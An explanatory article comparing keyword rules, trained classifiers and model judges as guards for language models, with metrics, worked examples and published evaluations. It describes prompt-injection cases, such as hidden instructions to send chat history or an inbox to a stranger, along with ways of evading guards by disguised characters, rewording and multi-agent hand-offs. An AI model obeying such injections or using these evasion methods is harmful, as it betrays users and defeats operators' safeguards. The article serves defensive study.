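# Keyword rules, trained classifiers and model judges as guards for language models: how each holds up under attack, and what combining them gains

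## The three kinds of guard and how their robustness is measured

Developers who build applications on large language models often add guards, which are components outside the main model that inspect an input, output or tool call and decide whether to allow it. The main model has usually been trained to refuse some requests, but that training sometimes fails, and application developers cannot easily change it. They can add, replace or tighten a guard without changing the model. Some guards are a single line of pattern matching, others are small models trained for the job, and others are full language models instructed to judge what another model reads and writes.

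Guards have to deal with two sorts of attack. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its operator forbids. A prompt injection comes from someone else: the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions try to redirect it. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is normally the victim, and the user's own message looks perfectly ordinary. (Usage in the literature is loose. Many authors call any hostile instruction a prompt injection and add "indirect" for the hidden sort.)

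### Where a guard can sit

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel assistant that receives a request for a five-day beach trip under $2,000. The request is benign, which makes it useful for tracing where a guard can act.

An input guard can screen the user's message before the model receives it. When the assistant browses travel sites, a guard can screen each page before its text reaches the model. When the assistant then makes a tool call to request flight prices from the web, a guard can check which tool the model has picked and what it is about to send; a list of permitted booking sites might be enough. The prices that come back are also outside text, so a guard can screen them too. Finally, an output guard can check the finished itinerary before the user sees it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the company's guard toolkit,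 lists input, retrieval, execution and output among these positions and describes input and output as the most common. A harmless request can therefore go through five checks, and a mistake at any of them can make it fail.

Now suppose one of the travel pages contains a prompt injection, hidden instructions for the assistant to send the user's chat history to a stranger's server. A guard on the user's message can't catch the injection, because it isn't in that message. The guard on web pages might catch it, and if that fails, the guard on tool calls might still catch the outgoing request.

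### Rule filters, trained classifiers and model judges

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guards by technique into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based. The survey also tests guards against jailbreaks and compares the results. Rule filters, trained classifiers and model judges are plainer names for roughly the same three groups.

A rule filter applies a fixed, written condition. It may be a keyword list, an allowlist of permitted addresses or a regular expression, which is a compact notation for a pattern of characters. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* gives the example of a US social security number, which is three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. Anyone can read the rule and see why it fired, and the same text always gets the same result. However, the rule matches characters without regard to their meaning.

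A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text to return a score or a label for a fixed set of hazards. Meta's PromptGuard 2, a typical example, comes in two versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, far fewer than the models they protect. Each version scores how strongly a text resembles an explicit jailbreak. The developer sets a threshold, and the guard blocks any text that scores above it. The training examples determine what counts as an attack, so changing that requires retraining.

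A model judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a written policy and decides whether a text or action breaks it. For instance, Meta's AlignmentCheck receives the user's original goal, a record of the agent's steps so far and the action the agent has just chosen, and decides whether that action serves a different goal. Developers can change a model judge's policy by editing a few paragraphs of English.

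The boundary between classifiers and judges is a bit fuzzy. Llama Guard is a language model, and Wang and colleagues classify it as LLM-based, but Meta fine-tuned it to sort text into set hazard categories. If we group guards by whether their policy comes from labelled examples or from an instruction written for the occasion, Llama Guard belongs with the trained classifiers. This distinction matters more for robustness than whether the guard is a language model, because the source of the policy determines which unfamiliar inputs are likely to cause trouble.

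### One slot, three kinds of filling

Programmable frameworks let a developer attach any of the three at the same point. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, first described in *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), acts as a proxy between user and model. Guards in the toolkit are called "rails". Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) defines a rail, at its simplest, as any function that returns a yes or no about some text. The developer lists the checks to run on the user's input in a configuration file. Red Hat's tutorial puts a single regular expression in that list, then about three dozen, then a 200-million-parameter classifier from ProtectAI. A judge can go in the same list. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* includes a check that puts the user's message into a prompt, asks a language model whether to block it, and blocks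 it if the answer is "yes".

The tutorial also compares the patterns with the classifier on thirteen short prompts. The longer set of patterns got five right. It missed four attacks and blocked four harmless messages, including a request for help getting a laptop into recovery mode. The classifier got twelve right. Eight of the thirteen prompts were included because the patterns had failed on them, so the comparison illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often either guard errs in use.

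LlamaFirewall, Meta's equivalent, assigns guards to messages by role: user, system, assistant, tool or memory. *How to use LlamaFirewall* attaches PromptGuard to user messages, and the *Regex scanner tutorial* attaches a regular-expression scanner to the same role. According to *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, the layer that holds regular expressions also accepts simple prompts for a language model. Whichever guard is used, the application receives a decision to allow or block, a reason and a score.

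Each guard takes only a line or two of configuration, so developers can easily combine several. They can arrange them as a veto, where any one guard can block, or as a cascade, where a guard that needs little compute sends only suspicious cases to one that needs more.

### Counting misses and false alarms together

The pass rate is the share of attack inputs that a guard lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Published evaluations often emphasize one of the two, but comparing guards requires both. Suppose an application receives 1,000 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests in a month, and its developer can choose among three guards.

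| Invented guard | Pass rate | Attacks let through | False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 50 | 10% | 10,000 | 8.7% |
| Lenient | 20% | 200 | 0.5% | 500 | 61.5% |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100,000 | 1.0% |

A guard that blocks every request scores best on pass rate alone, but it makes the application unusable. By that measure, the strict guard is four times better than the lenient one, but it blocks 9,500 more legitimate requests to stop 150 more attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attack could do. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does a similar calculation for defences against deception, suggests that a callback before a large bank transfer may justify more false alarms than a block on routine calls would.

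The last column also depends on how rare attacks are. If the number of attacks falls to 100 and everything else stays the same, real attacks make up under 1% of the strict guard's alarms and about 14% of the lenient one's. Measured detectors show the same effect. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had a respectable summary score, but when attacks were 2% of the cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the "hard negatives", which are non-attacks that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false-alarm rate therefore also means little unless one knows which harmless inputs were used to measure it.

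False alarms add up for an agent, because a guard inspects many outputs during one task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran detectors on ordinary tool outputs from simulated office, travel and banking tasks. One classifier, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because one flagged output is enough to stop a task.

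### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

The pass rate of a guard that returns a score depends on the threshold at which it flags an input. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. To compare two such guards fairly, an evaluator sets each threshold so that both guards flag the same share of harmless inputs, usually 1%, and then reports the share of attacks each one catches. This measure is called detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, and it equals one minus the pass rate at that threshold.

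The usual alternative is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless prompt. It can hide large differences in how many attacks guards catch at a low false-alarm rate. On Meta's private English test, Chennabasappa and colleagues report nearly equal AUCs for the first PromptGuard (0.987) and the larger PromptGuard 2 (0.98), but at a 1% false-alarm rate the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%. The first PromptGuard scored most harmless prompts below most attacks, which gave it a high AUC, but a small fraction of harmless prompts scored so high that a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms to 1% let most attacks through.

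Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high. In the invented example it produces 1,000 false alarms, as many as there are attacks. An agent that reads fifty tool outputs per task would lose about two in five harmless tasks at that rate, if the false alarms were independent. Liu argues for the measure because a guard on tool outputs checks far more harmless text than injected text. He admits a bias in how he applies it, since he chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs he then tested, whereas a real deployment has to set the threshold in advance. The chosen threshold can also be unstable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one classifier five times with different random seeds, and the same selection procedure gave thresholds ranging from 0.01 to 0.904.

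Rule filters fit this scheme badly. A pattern either matches or doesn't, so a given rule set has one pass rate and one false-alarm rate, and changing them requires rewriting the rules. Judges can be made to fit by turning their answers into scores. Liu used the probability that the judge's first word would be "Yes", relative to "No", as the score.

### Passing the guard is not yet a successful attack

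The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the whole system does the forbidden thing. Wang and colleagues write the condition as a conjunction: the guard allows the text, and the model produces the harmful result. For a guard on the input that gives

attack success rate = pass rate × share of the passed attacks that the model carries out.

For a guard on the output the order is reversed, since the model must first comply and the guard must then miss it.

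The second factor, the chance that the model obeys an attack that reaches it, can be small. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ten models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions. Only 17.6% of attacks succeeded with no guard in place, and PromptGuard 2 reduced that to 7.5%. The guard therefore let through roughly 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The 7.5% alone could suggest that it stopped more than nine attacks in ten, but the models had resisted most of them unaided. Papers also use "attack success" for different quantities. Shire and Kim use it for getting past the detector alone, and they deliberately leave open whether the model behind it would obey.

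### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

All these rates depend on where the attacks came from. A fixed attack set is a list of inputs written without knowing which guard they would test. It takes little effort to use, is repeatable, and tests every guard on the same inputs. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the guard, for example by revising attempts that fail. Liu used a fixed set, as did Shire and Kim, and Liu states that his detection figures are therefore upper bounds.

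Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two across a range of defences. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones; with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the rise was 11.5 percentage points. Because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, they covered only 40 cases per model, chosen from those already known to be vulnerable, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to an average task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports adaptive success rates above 90% against most of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have rates near zero.

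An adaptive test's weakness is that its result depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so a guard that withstands one attacker may fail against a stronger one. But attackers can try again after a deployed system refuses them, and a test that uses a fixed list of attacks doesn't account for this.

### What people conclude

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence for rules. The only defence that held in its tests was an output filter in ordinary application code, which had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues support classifiers such as PromptGuard 2 because common jailbreaks are repetitive enough for a small, fast model to learn. They also support judges, because many hidden injections show up only as a change in what the agent does, and detecting that change takes a model that can compare the action with the user's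 request. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* presents combining several approaches as defence in depth. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue that none of these approaches provides a guarantee, because the checks are often error-prone learned models themselves and reduce risk without enforcing a limit.

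## The case for fixed rules, and where rewording defeats them

Security engineers defend rule filters with an argument that Corll (2026) makes in *The Mirror Design Pattern*. The first guard in a chain, which has to run on every request, should be fast, deterministic, auditable and "non-promptable", meaning that the text under inspection can't change how the guard works. The paper applies this argument to its own small trained classifier, compiled into a fixed table of weights, but a keyword list meets all four requirements at least as well.

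Speed matters most when there is a lot of text to scan. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for hidden instructions across more than 1.2 billion web pages. The researchers judged that learned detectors needed too much computing at that scale and used a list of 3,963 phrases instead. A rough calculation supports their choice. The smaller PromptGuard 2 model takes 19.3 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens (roughly a page of text) on an A100 GPU, according to Chennabasappa and colleagues. Classifying one such passage from each of 1.2 billion pages, one after another, would take about 268 days.

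Because a fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, a developer can keep a file of test sentences and rerun it after each change. If a customer complains about a blocked message, the developer can find the pattern responsible and correct it. A classifier's log would show a score, such as 0.93, which is harder to dispute or fix.

Rules meet the last requirement more clearly than the others. A model judge has to read the text it is judging, and that text may contain instructions addressed to the judge. Corll worries that such a guard adds a second instruction-following system to the security boundary. A regular expression doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can only get past it by writing something that doesn't match.

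### Keyword lists, patterns and clean-up

One regular expression can replace several entries in a keyword list. The pattern `refund(s|ed|ing)?` covers "refund", "refunds", "refunded" and "refunding". The pattern `will (\w+ ){0,3}refund` allows up to three words between "will" and "refund", so it matches "will happily refund" and "will of course refund", but also "will not refund".

Small spelling changes defeat both sorts of rule, so developers usually have the guard make a simplified copy of the text before matching. The copy is in lower case, with spaced-out letters joined up and look-alike characters replaced by ordinary ones. Shire and Kim's test set includes three common disguises: digits in place of letters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, and zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen but split a word in two for a pattern matcher. Standard Unicode normalization handles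 full-width letters but keeps the Cyrillic "е" distinct from the Latin "e", so the guard needs a separate table for look-alikes. An application with Russian-speaking users would also have to keep the original text, because that table garbles real Russian.

### A refund rule on twenty sentences

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that may explain the refund policy but must not promise anyone a refund, because staff make that decision. A guard checks each reply before the customer sees it. Some customers want a written promise, and a few ask the assistant to write in capitals or with odd spacing. Here are ten replies that promise a refund and ten that don't.

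| | Promises a refund | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We will refund your order. | Our refund policy is on the website. |
| 2 | I promise that we will refund you in full. | I can't promise you a refund. |
| 3 | WE WILL REFUND YOUR ORDER. | A colleague will decide whether we will refund your order. |
| 4 | We will r e f u n d your order. | You asked for a refund on Monday. |
| 5 | We will refund your order. (with a Cyrillic "е" in "refund") | Did the seller mention a refund? |
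| 6 | You'll get a refund by Friday. | If you want your money back, please fill in this form. |
| 7 | You can have your money back. | Your parcel will be back on the van by Friday. |
| 8 | The full amount will be back on your card by Friday. | The delivery charge is £4. |
| 9 | Consider the charge reversed. | Please keep your receipt. |
| 10 | You won't end up paying a penny for this. | Your new loyalty card is in the post. |

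The developer starts with a rule that blocks any reply containing "will refund", then adds clean-up, then widens the rule twice.

| Rule | Clean-up | Promises missed | Innocent replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will refund" | no | 8 | 1 |
| "will refund" | yes | 5 | 1 |
| "refund" or "money back" | yes | 3 | 6 |
| "refund", "back" or "charge" | yes | 1 | 8 |

Clean-up lets the rule catch promises 3, 4 and 5 without adding false alarms. Widening the rule catches four more but also flags seven more innocent replies, including "I can't promise you a refund", which is what the shop wants its assistant to say. By the last row, the guard blocks almost everything but still misses promise 10.

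The developer could write exceptions, such as ignoring "refund" when it follows "can't promise". But then "I can't promise you a refund today, but you'll have it tomorrow" would pass. The problem is worse in whole conversations. If a customer asks whether the money is coming back and the assistant replies "Yes", no pattern applied to the reply could separate that "Yes" from the harmless ones.

Clean-up works on spelling because readers must still be able to recognize a disguised "refund", which limits the number of possible disguises, and most of them can be mapped back to the same six letters. Promises 6 to 10 share no string to map back to. They share what a customer would reasonably expect after reading them, which is what the shop's policy is about. The rule checks the characters, which are only a rough proxy for that expectation.

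### How much keyword rules catch

The twenty sentences were invented, and a different twenty would give different counts. Published measurements also depend on how well the patterns happen to fit the test set. In some, the patterns catch almost no attacks, and in others they catch nearly three quarters.

Shire and Kim's result is at the bottom of the range. They wrote keyword and regular-expression patterns for four kinds of attack, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, and didn't adjust them afterwards. In the main test, the patterns caught 3.5% of the attacks and flagged no innocent prompts. But they flagged 337 of 1,472 innocent prompts about security topics (22.9%), because people who write about attacks use the same words as attackers. Shire and Kim meant these rules as a lower bound, so 3.5% isn't a fair estimate of what a carefully maintained list could catch.

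Other rule sets did far better. A regular-expression baseline in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) caught 68.8% of attacks and flagged 12.9% of harmless text, while a public classifier from ProtectAI caught 88.8% and flagged 7.0%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a largely regex-based engine on 50 synthetic business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. The engine caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents.

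Broken down by type of attack, that last result is weaker evidence that rules can cope with rewording. The engine caught all 18 injections that tried to send data out, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only three of six that tried to override instructions and one of six that tried to extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Perhaps the first group is easier to catch because such an attack usually has to mention a destination, a role or a tool, which leaves fewer ways to phrase it. With only six cases of each type, though, it's hard to be confident.

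In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) placed eight regular expressions in front of simple stand-in servers and tested them against attacks before and after rewording. In a first test with 17 attack probes, the rules stopped every jailbreak and every leak of the system prompt. Maiorano then assembled a broader set of 60 attack templates and told a language model to reword each one five times, keeping the intent and avoiding the original trigger words.

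| Attack type | Blocked as written | Blocked after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System-prompt leak | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

Rewording made the guard miss most of the jailbreaks it had been catching, though the samples were small, one model produced all the rewordings, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 to see whether they kept their intent. The guard's catch rate had already fallen further without any rewording, from every jailbreak in the first test to 20% in the second (95% interval 8% to 42%), because the second test contained more kinds of attack. A perfect score on a short list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a keyword rule works.

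Guards that are language models are less vulnerable to rewording than fixed rules are. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording instructions in English barely changed the verdicts of general-purpose models used as guards.

### Rules on structured fields

Rules do much better when they check for text with a fixed form. Wang and colleagues mention a detector that uses regular expressions to find phone numbers and email addresses. Although a phone number can be written in several ways, it can't be replaced with a synonym.

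Fixed rules are even more reliable for tool calls. Suppose an agent makes payments through a tool with separate fields for the payee's account number and the amount, and a rule permits payments only to twelve approved accounts. An attacker can word a hidden instruction in any way, and it may fool the agent. But to steal money, the attacker must get the agent to put the attacker's account number in the payee field, where the rule can check it against the list however the instruction was worded.

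This protection covers only the payee. The agent could still pay an approved supplier a hundred times too much, unless another rule limits the amount. If the tool has a free-text field for a message to the payee, that field has all the problems of the refund rule. The allowlist also blocks payments to legitimate new suppliers until someone adds their accounts, so it suits a company with a dozen regular suppliers better than an assistant that buys from sites across the web.

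Maiorano tested some rules of this sort: a cap on response length, an allowlist with a single permitted model name, and a limit of five requests a second. These rules eliminated all ten findings of runaway resource use. Maiorano gives only weak evidence for the further claim that they resist rewording. They blocked 0% of the attacks both before and after rewording, because they don't look at the wording of a chat message. The argument about account numbers supports the claim better, since a model name that isn't on the allowlist stays off it however the request is worded.

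As a side effect, the request limit also cut off a series of probes for sensitive information before they reached the step that would have leaked it. The server therefore appeared protected against leaks when it was only limiting requests. If the operator later raised the limit for heavy users, the leak would return.

Some coding agents have a blocklist of shell commands. Although these commands look like structured actions, the blocklists tend to fail in the same way as keyword lists, because a shell offers many ways to write the same operation and the list covers only those its author thought of.

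### CodeShield and insecure code

Fixed rules work better on program code than on free text, but not as well as on account numbers. Code's strict grammar lets a rule refer to the structure of a program as well as its characters, but programmers can still write the same mistake in many ways.

CodeShield, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, applies fixed rules to code that a language model has written. Some rules are regular expressions, and others use Semgrep, a tool that matches patterns against the parsed structure of a program, so that spacing and variable names make no difference. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that, without being attacked, copies a popular but unsafe snippet from the web. The snippet builds a database query by joining the user's input directly to the query text, which lets a malicious user add their own commands. CodeShield rejects the code,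 the agent tries again, and the new version passes because it sends the user's input separately from the query.

To test the rules, evaluators hand-labelled 50 pieces of model-written code in each of several programming languages. CodeShield had a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the code it flagged was insecure, and it found 79% of the insecure code. These figures are strong compared with those for keyword rules on prompts. However, no attacker had disguised the code to avoid the rules, so the 79% would probably fall against someone who was trying to. Chennabasappa and colleagues also acknowledge that CodeShield can miss subtle or context-dependent flaws. For example, a query might be safe in one program and dangerous in another because of a check elsewhere in the code.

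CodeShield works in two tiers. The first uses lightweight pattern matching and takes about 60 milliseconds. If it finds something suspicious, a more thorough analysis takes about 300 milliseconds. In Meta's deployment, the first tier settled about 90% of cases, typically in under 70 milliseconds. Rules aren't always the fastest option, though. The smaller PromptGuard 2 takes about a third as long as CodeShield's first tier, although it needs a GPU to run that fast and detects a different kind of problem.

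### CaMeL: rules about where data came from

A payee allowlist only works if someone knows the right payees in advance. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, can instead apply rules based on where a value came from (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). It changes how the whole agent works, so it is more than a guard, but the checks it makes before each tool call are rule filters.

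Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that has arrived by email. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs code:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes the payment.
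2. The interpreter runs this program. When it needs something from the email, it calls the quarantined model, which reads the email and returns the two values. The quarantined model has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who is allowed to read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the developer's policies. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these as Python functions that take the call, its arguments and the records attached to them, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

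The design guarantees what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the plan contains branches, text in the email can influence which branch the program takes, but it can't add a new step. An email that asks the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger will fail however well it is written, because the model that makes the plan never reads it.

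The guarantee doesn't cover the values themselves. A hidden instruction could get the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's, and the program would then pay the attacker while still following its plan. The policies have to prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule that permits a transfer only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would block the false account number, but it would also block payment of a genuine invoice, since that account number arrived by email too. The developer could make an exception for known suppliers, but that means going back to an allowlist.

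*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of the injections in the AgentDojo benchmark and completes a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drop in completed tasks "comparatively modest". They expect it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which is plausible because the privileged model has to plan the whole job without seeing the material. Some requests will remain difficult even for an excellent planner. If a user writes "do whatever my manager's email asks", the steps are in the email, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read.

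The guarantee also fails when agents hand work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The first agent read the applicant database, which contained a hidden instruction. The second put the resulting summary into its request to the third, which handled messages. The third treated the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as coming from its user. It emailed the data to an outsider, even though every agent had followed its own plan.

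This failure was rare in their broader tests. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to 0.0% with the researchers' protocol, which sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. The protocol also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models. The researchers ran all of these tests without policies, so the figures measure the protection from separating the plan from the data, not what rules on individual tool calls would add.

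Nikolaou and colleagues point out a different limit. CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, while the program is running. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, the agent might spend a long time analysing an alert and find only at the final step that it lacks approval. A policy such as "every ticket that is opened must eventually be closed" is harder still to enforce, because no single call breaks it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks every path through the plan before the agent starts. It can express both rules, but it sometimes rejects a safe plan because it treats loops in a simplified way.

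None of these rules covers what a text claims. If a hotel's web page causes the quarantined model to describe a bad hotel as excellent, a travel assistant could pass that description on to the user without making a forbidden tool call. Likewise, the shop's assistant could run under CaMeL with a full set of tool policies and still tell a customer to consider the charge reversed.

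## The case for trained classifiers, and what perturbed and unfamiliar inputs do to them

"You won't end up paying a penny for this" got past every version of the shop's refund rule. A trained classifier could catch it without anyone having thought of the phrase. The developer would label a few thousand past replies as promises or innocent and train a model to separate the two groups. If the examples included other ways of telling customers they will pay nothing, the model would probably give this sentence a high score. A classifier can therefore recognize new wordings, but what it learns depends on the developer's examples, and attackers can write something unlike them.

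### From labelled examples to a threshold

A classifier takes a text x and returns a score s(x) between 0 and 1, which developers usually read as the probability that x is an attack. Training shows the model one labelled example after another and adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty, normally the cross-entropy:

penalty = −ln s(x) if x is an attack, and −ln(1 − s(x)) if x is harmless.

An attack that scores 0.9 costs 0.11 and one that scores 0.1 costs 2.3, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

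The developer then picks a threshold t, and the guard blocks any text with s(x) ≥ t. To hold false alarms to 1%, the developer might score 1,000 harmless replies that the model hasn't trained on and set t equal to the tenth-highest score, so that ten of them trigger the guard. The false-alarm rate on new replies of the same sort could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%, because 1,000 is a small sample, and it could be much higher on harmless replies of a different sort.

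That calculation does not include attacks, which is how a few high-scoring harmless texts left the first PromptGuard catching only 21.2% of attacks. The two sizes of PromptGuard 2 show a milder version of the problem. On Meta's English test, Chennabasappa and colleagues report a higher AUC for the small version (0.995) than for the large one (0.98), but at a 1% false-alarm rate the small version caught 88.7% of attacks and the large one 97.5%. A developer who chose by AUC would therefore pick the small version, which missed more than four times as many attacks at that false-alarm rate.

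PromptGuard 2 improved on the first PromptGuard partly because its task was narrower. The first version was meant to detect any text that might divert an agent from its goal, and it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. PromptGuard 2 is meant to detect only explicit jailbreak techniques. Meta also gave it more varied training data and added a term to the training loss that discourages overconfident predictions on harmless text.

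### Small encoders and guards built on language models

PromptGuard 2 is an encoder, a model that reads a passage in one pass and returns a score but cannot write text. The large version takes 92.4 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on an A100 GPU, nearly five times as long as the small one.

Qwen3Guard, like Llama Guard, is a language model fine-tuned to answer with a label and a hazard category. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on 1.19 million examples. Their policy has nine categories, including violence, personal information and, for inputs only, jailbreaks. To stop the model from treating ordinary words as warning signs, the team paired unsafe questions with similarly worded safe ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Larger Qwen models voted on the labels for texts that no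 person had labelled, so the guard's decisions partly reflect theirs.

Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label for texts on which reasonable policies differ. To find these, the team split the training data in half. On each half, they trained two models, changing the mix of examples so that one leaned towards "safe" and the other towards "unsafe". They then ran both models on the other half and labelled a text controversial if the two disagreed. An application can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

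The choice of mode greatly affects the results. The team reports F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode scores higher, at 82.8 against 68.9 for strict mode. The people who labelled the two benchmarks evidently used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

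Taking the better mode on each of seven English prompt benchmarks, the team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for the model, against 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competitor, and 79.4 for Llama Guard 3. But developers have to choose a mode before they know how anyone would label their application's traffic. Either mode alone averages about 86, which is slightly below PolyGuard but still well above Llama Guard 3.

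### Training a classifier from a written policy

The strongest case for trained classifiers comes from a system with a much narrower purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain such as chemical weapons.

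The developers first write a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training then writes questions and answers for each category. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, while keeping their labels. The developers then fine-tune two classifiers on the results, one for inputs and one for outputs. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score crosses a set threshold.

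These guards are language models, but they count as trained classifiers because the policy shapes them only through their training data. When the policy changes, the developers can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain, which answers the common objection that classifiers need months of fresh labelling for each new policy.

The permitted categories help catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Adding them to the training data improved detection by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues think this is because a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry gives some of it high scores. The threshold then has to rise to let the harmless chemistry through, which lets attacks through too.

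### Thousands of hours of attempts

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and no participant got more than six across all their reports.

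These figures may even overstate the attackers' success. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied on very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms, or on questions reworded until they were nearly harmless.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and refusing that much gives a guard a large advantage in a contest like this one. The result shows that a classifier can resist skilled attackers for a long time, but it doesn't show that a classifier with a refusal rate low enough for practical use can do so.

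Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected to the goal itself because he would have counted a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions as evidence of a worrying gap. Whether he is right depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model in which a project has N steps and fails if any step fails. An attacker using an unprotected model completes each step with probability 0.95. With the classifiers in place, the best participant's results imply that the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail 40% of the time. If partial detail gives a 0.5 chance of completing a step, the probability per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

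| Steps | Chance of finishing, unprotected | Chance of finishing, guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% |
| 50 | 7.7% | about 2 in a million |

Under these assumptions, partial jailbreaks are nearly useless for a fifty-step project but very useful for a five-step one, where Willison's objection still holds. The model also assumes that steps are independent and that attackers can't retry, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could often recover from a bad answer by asking again.

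### A version that people could use

Anthropic then built a second system with smaller classifiers, more training data and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. On jailbreak attempts held out from training, the guarded model refused over 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. They also resisted more of these attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that Anthropic had only prompted to act as the classifier.

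The 0.38 points amount to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. False alarms were more common in chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of everyday chemistry questions and flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A tutor for chemistry students would need a different threshold or a better classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on such questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones lacked the capacity to distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

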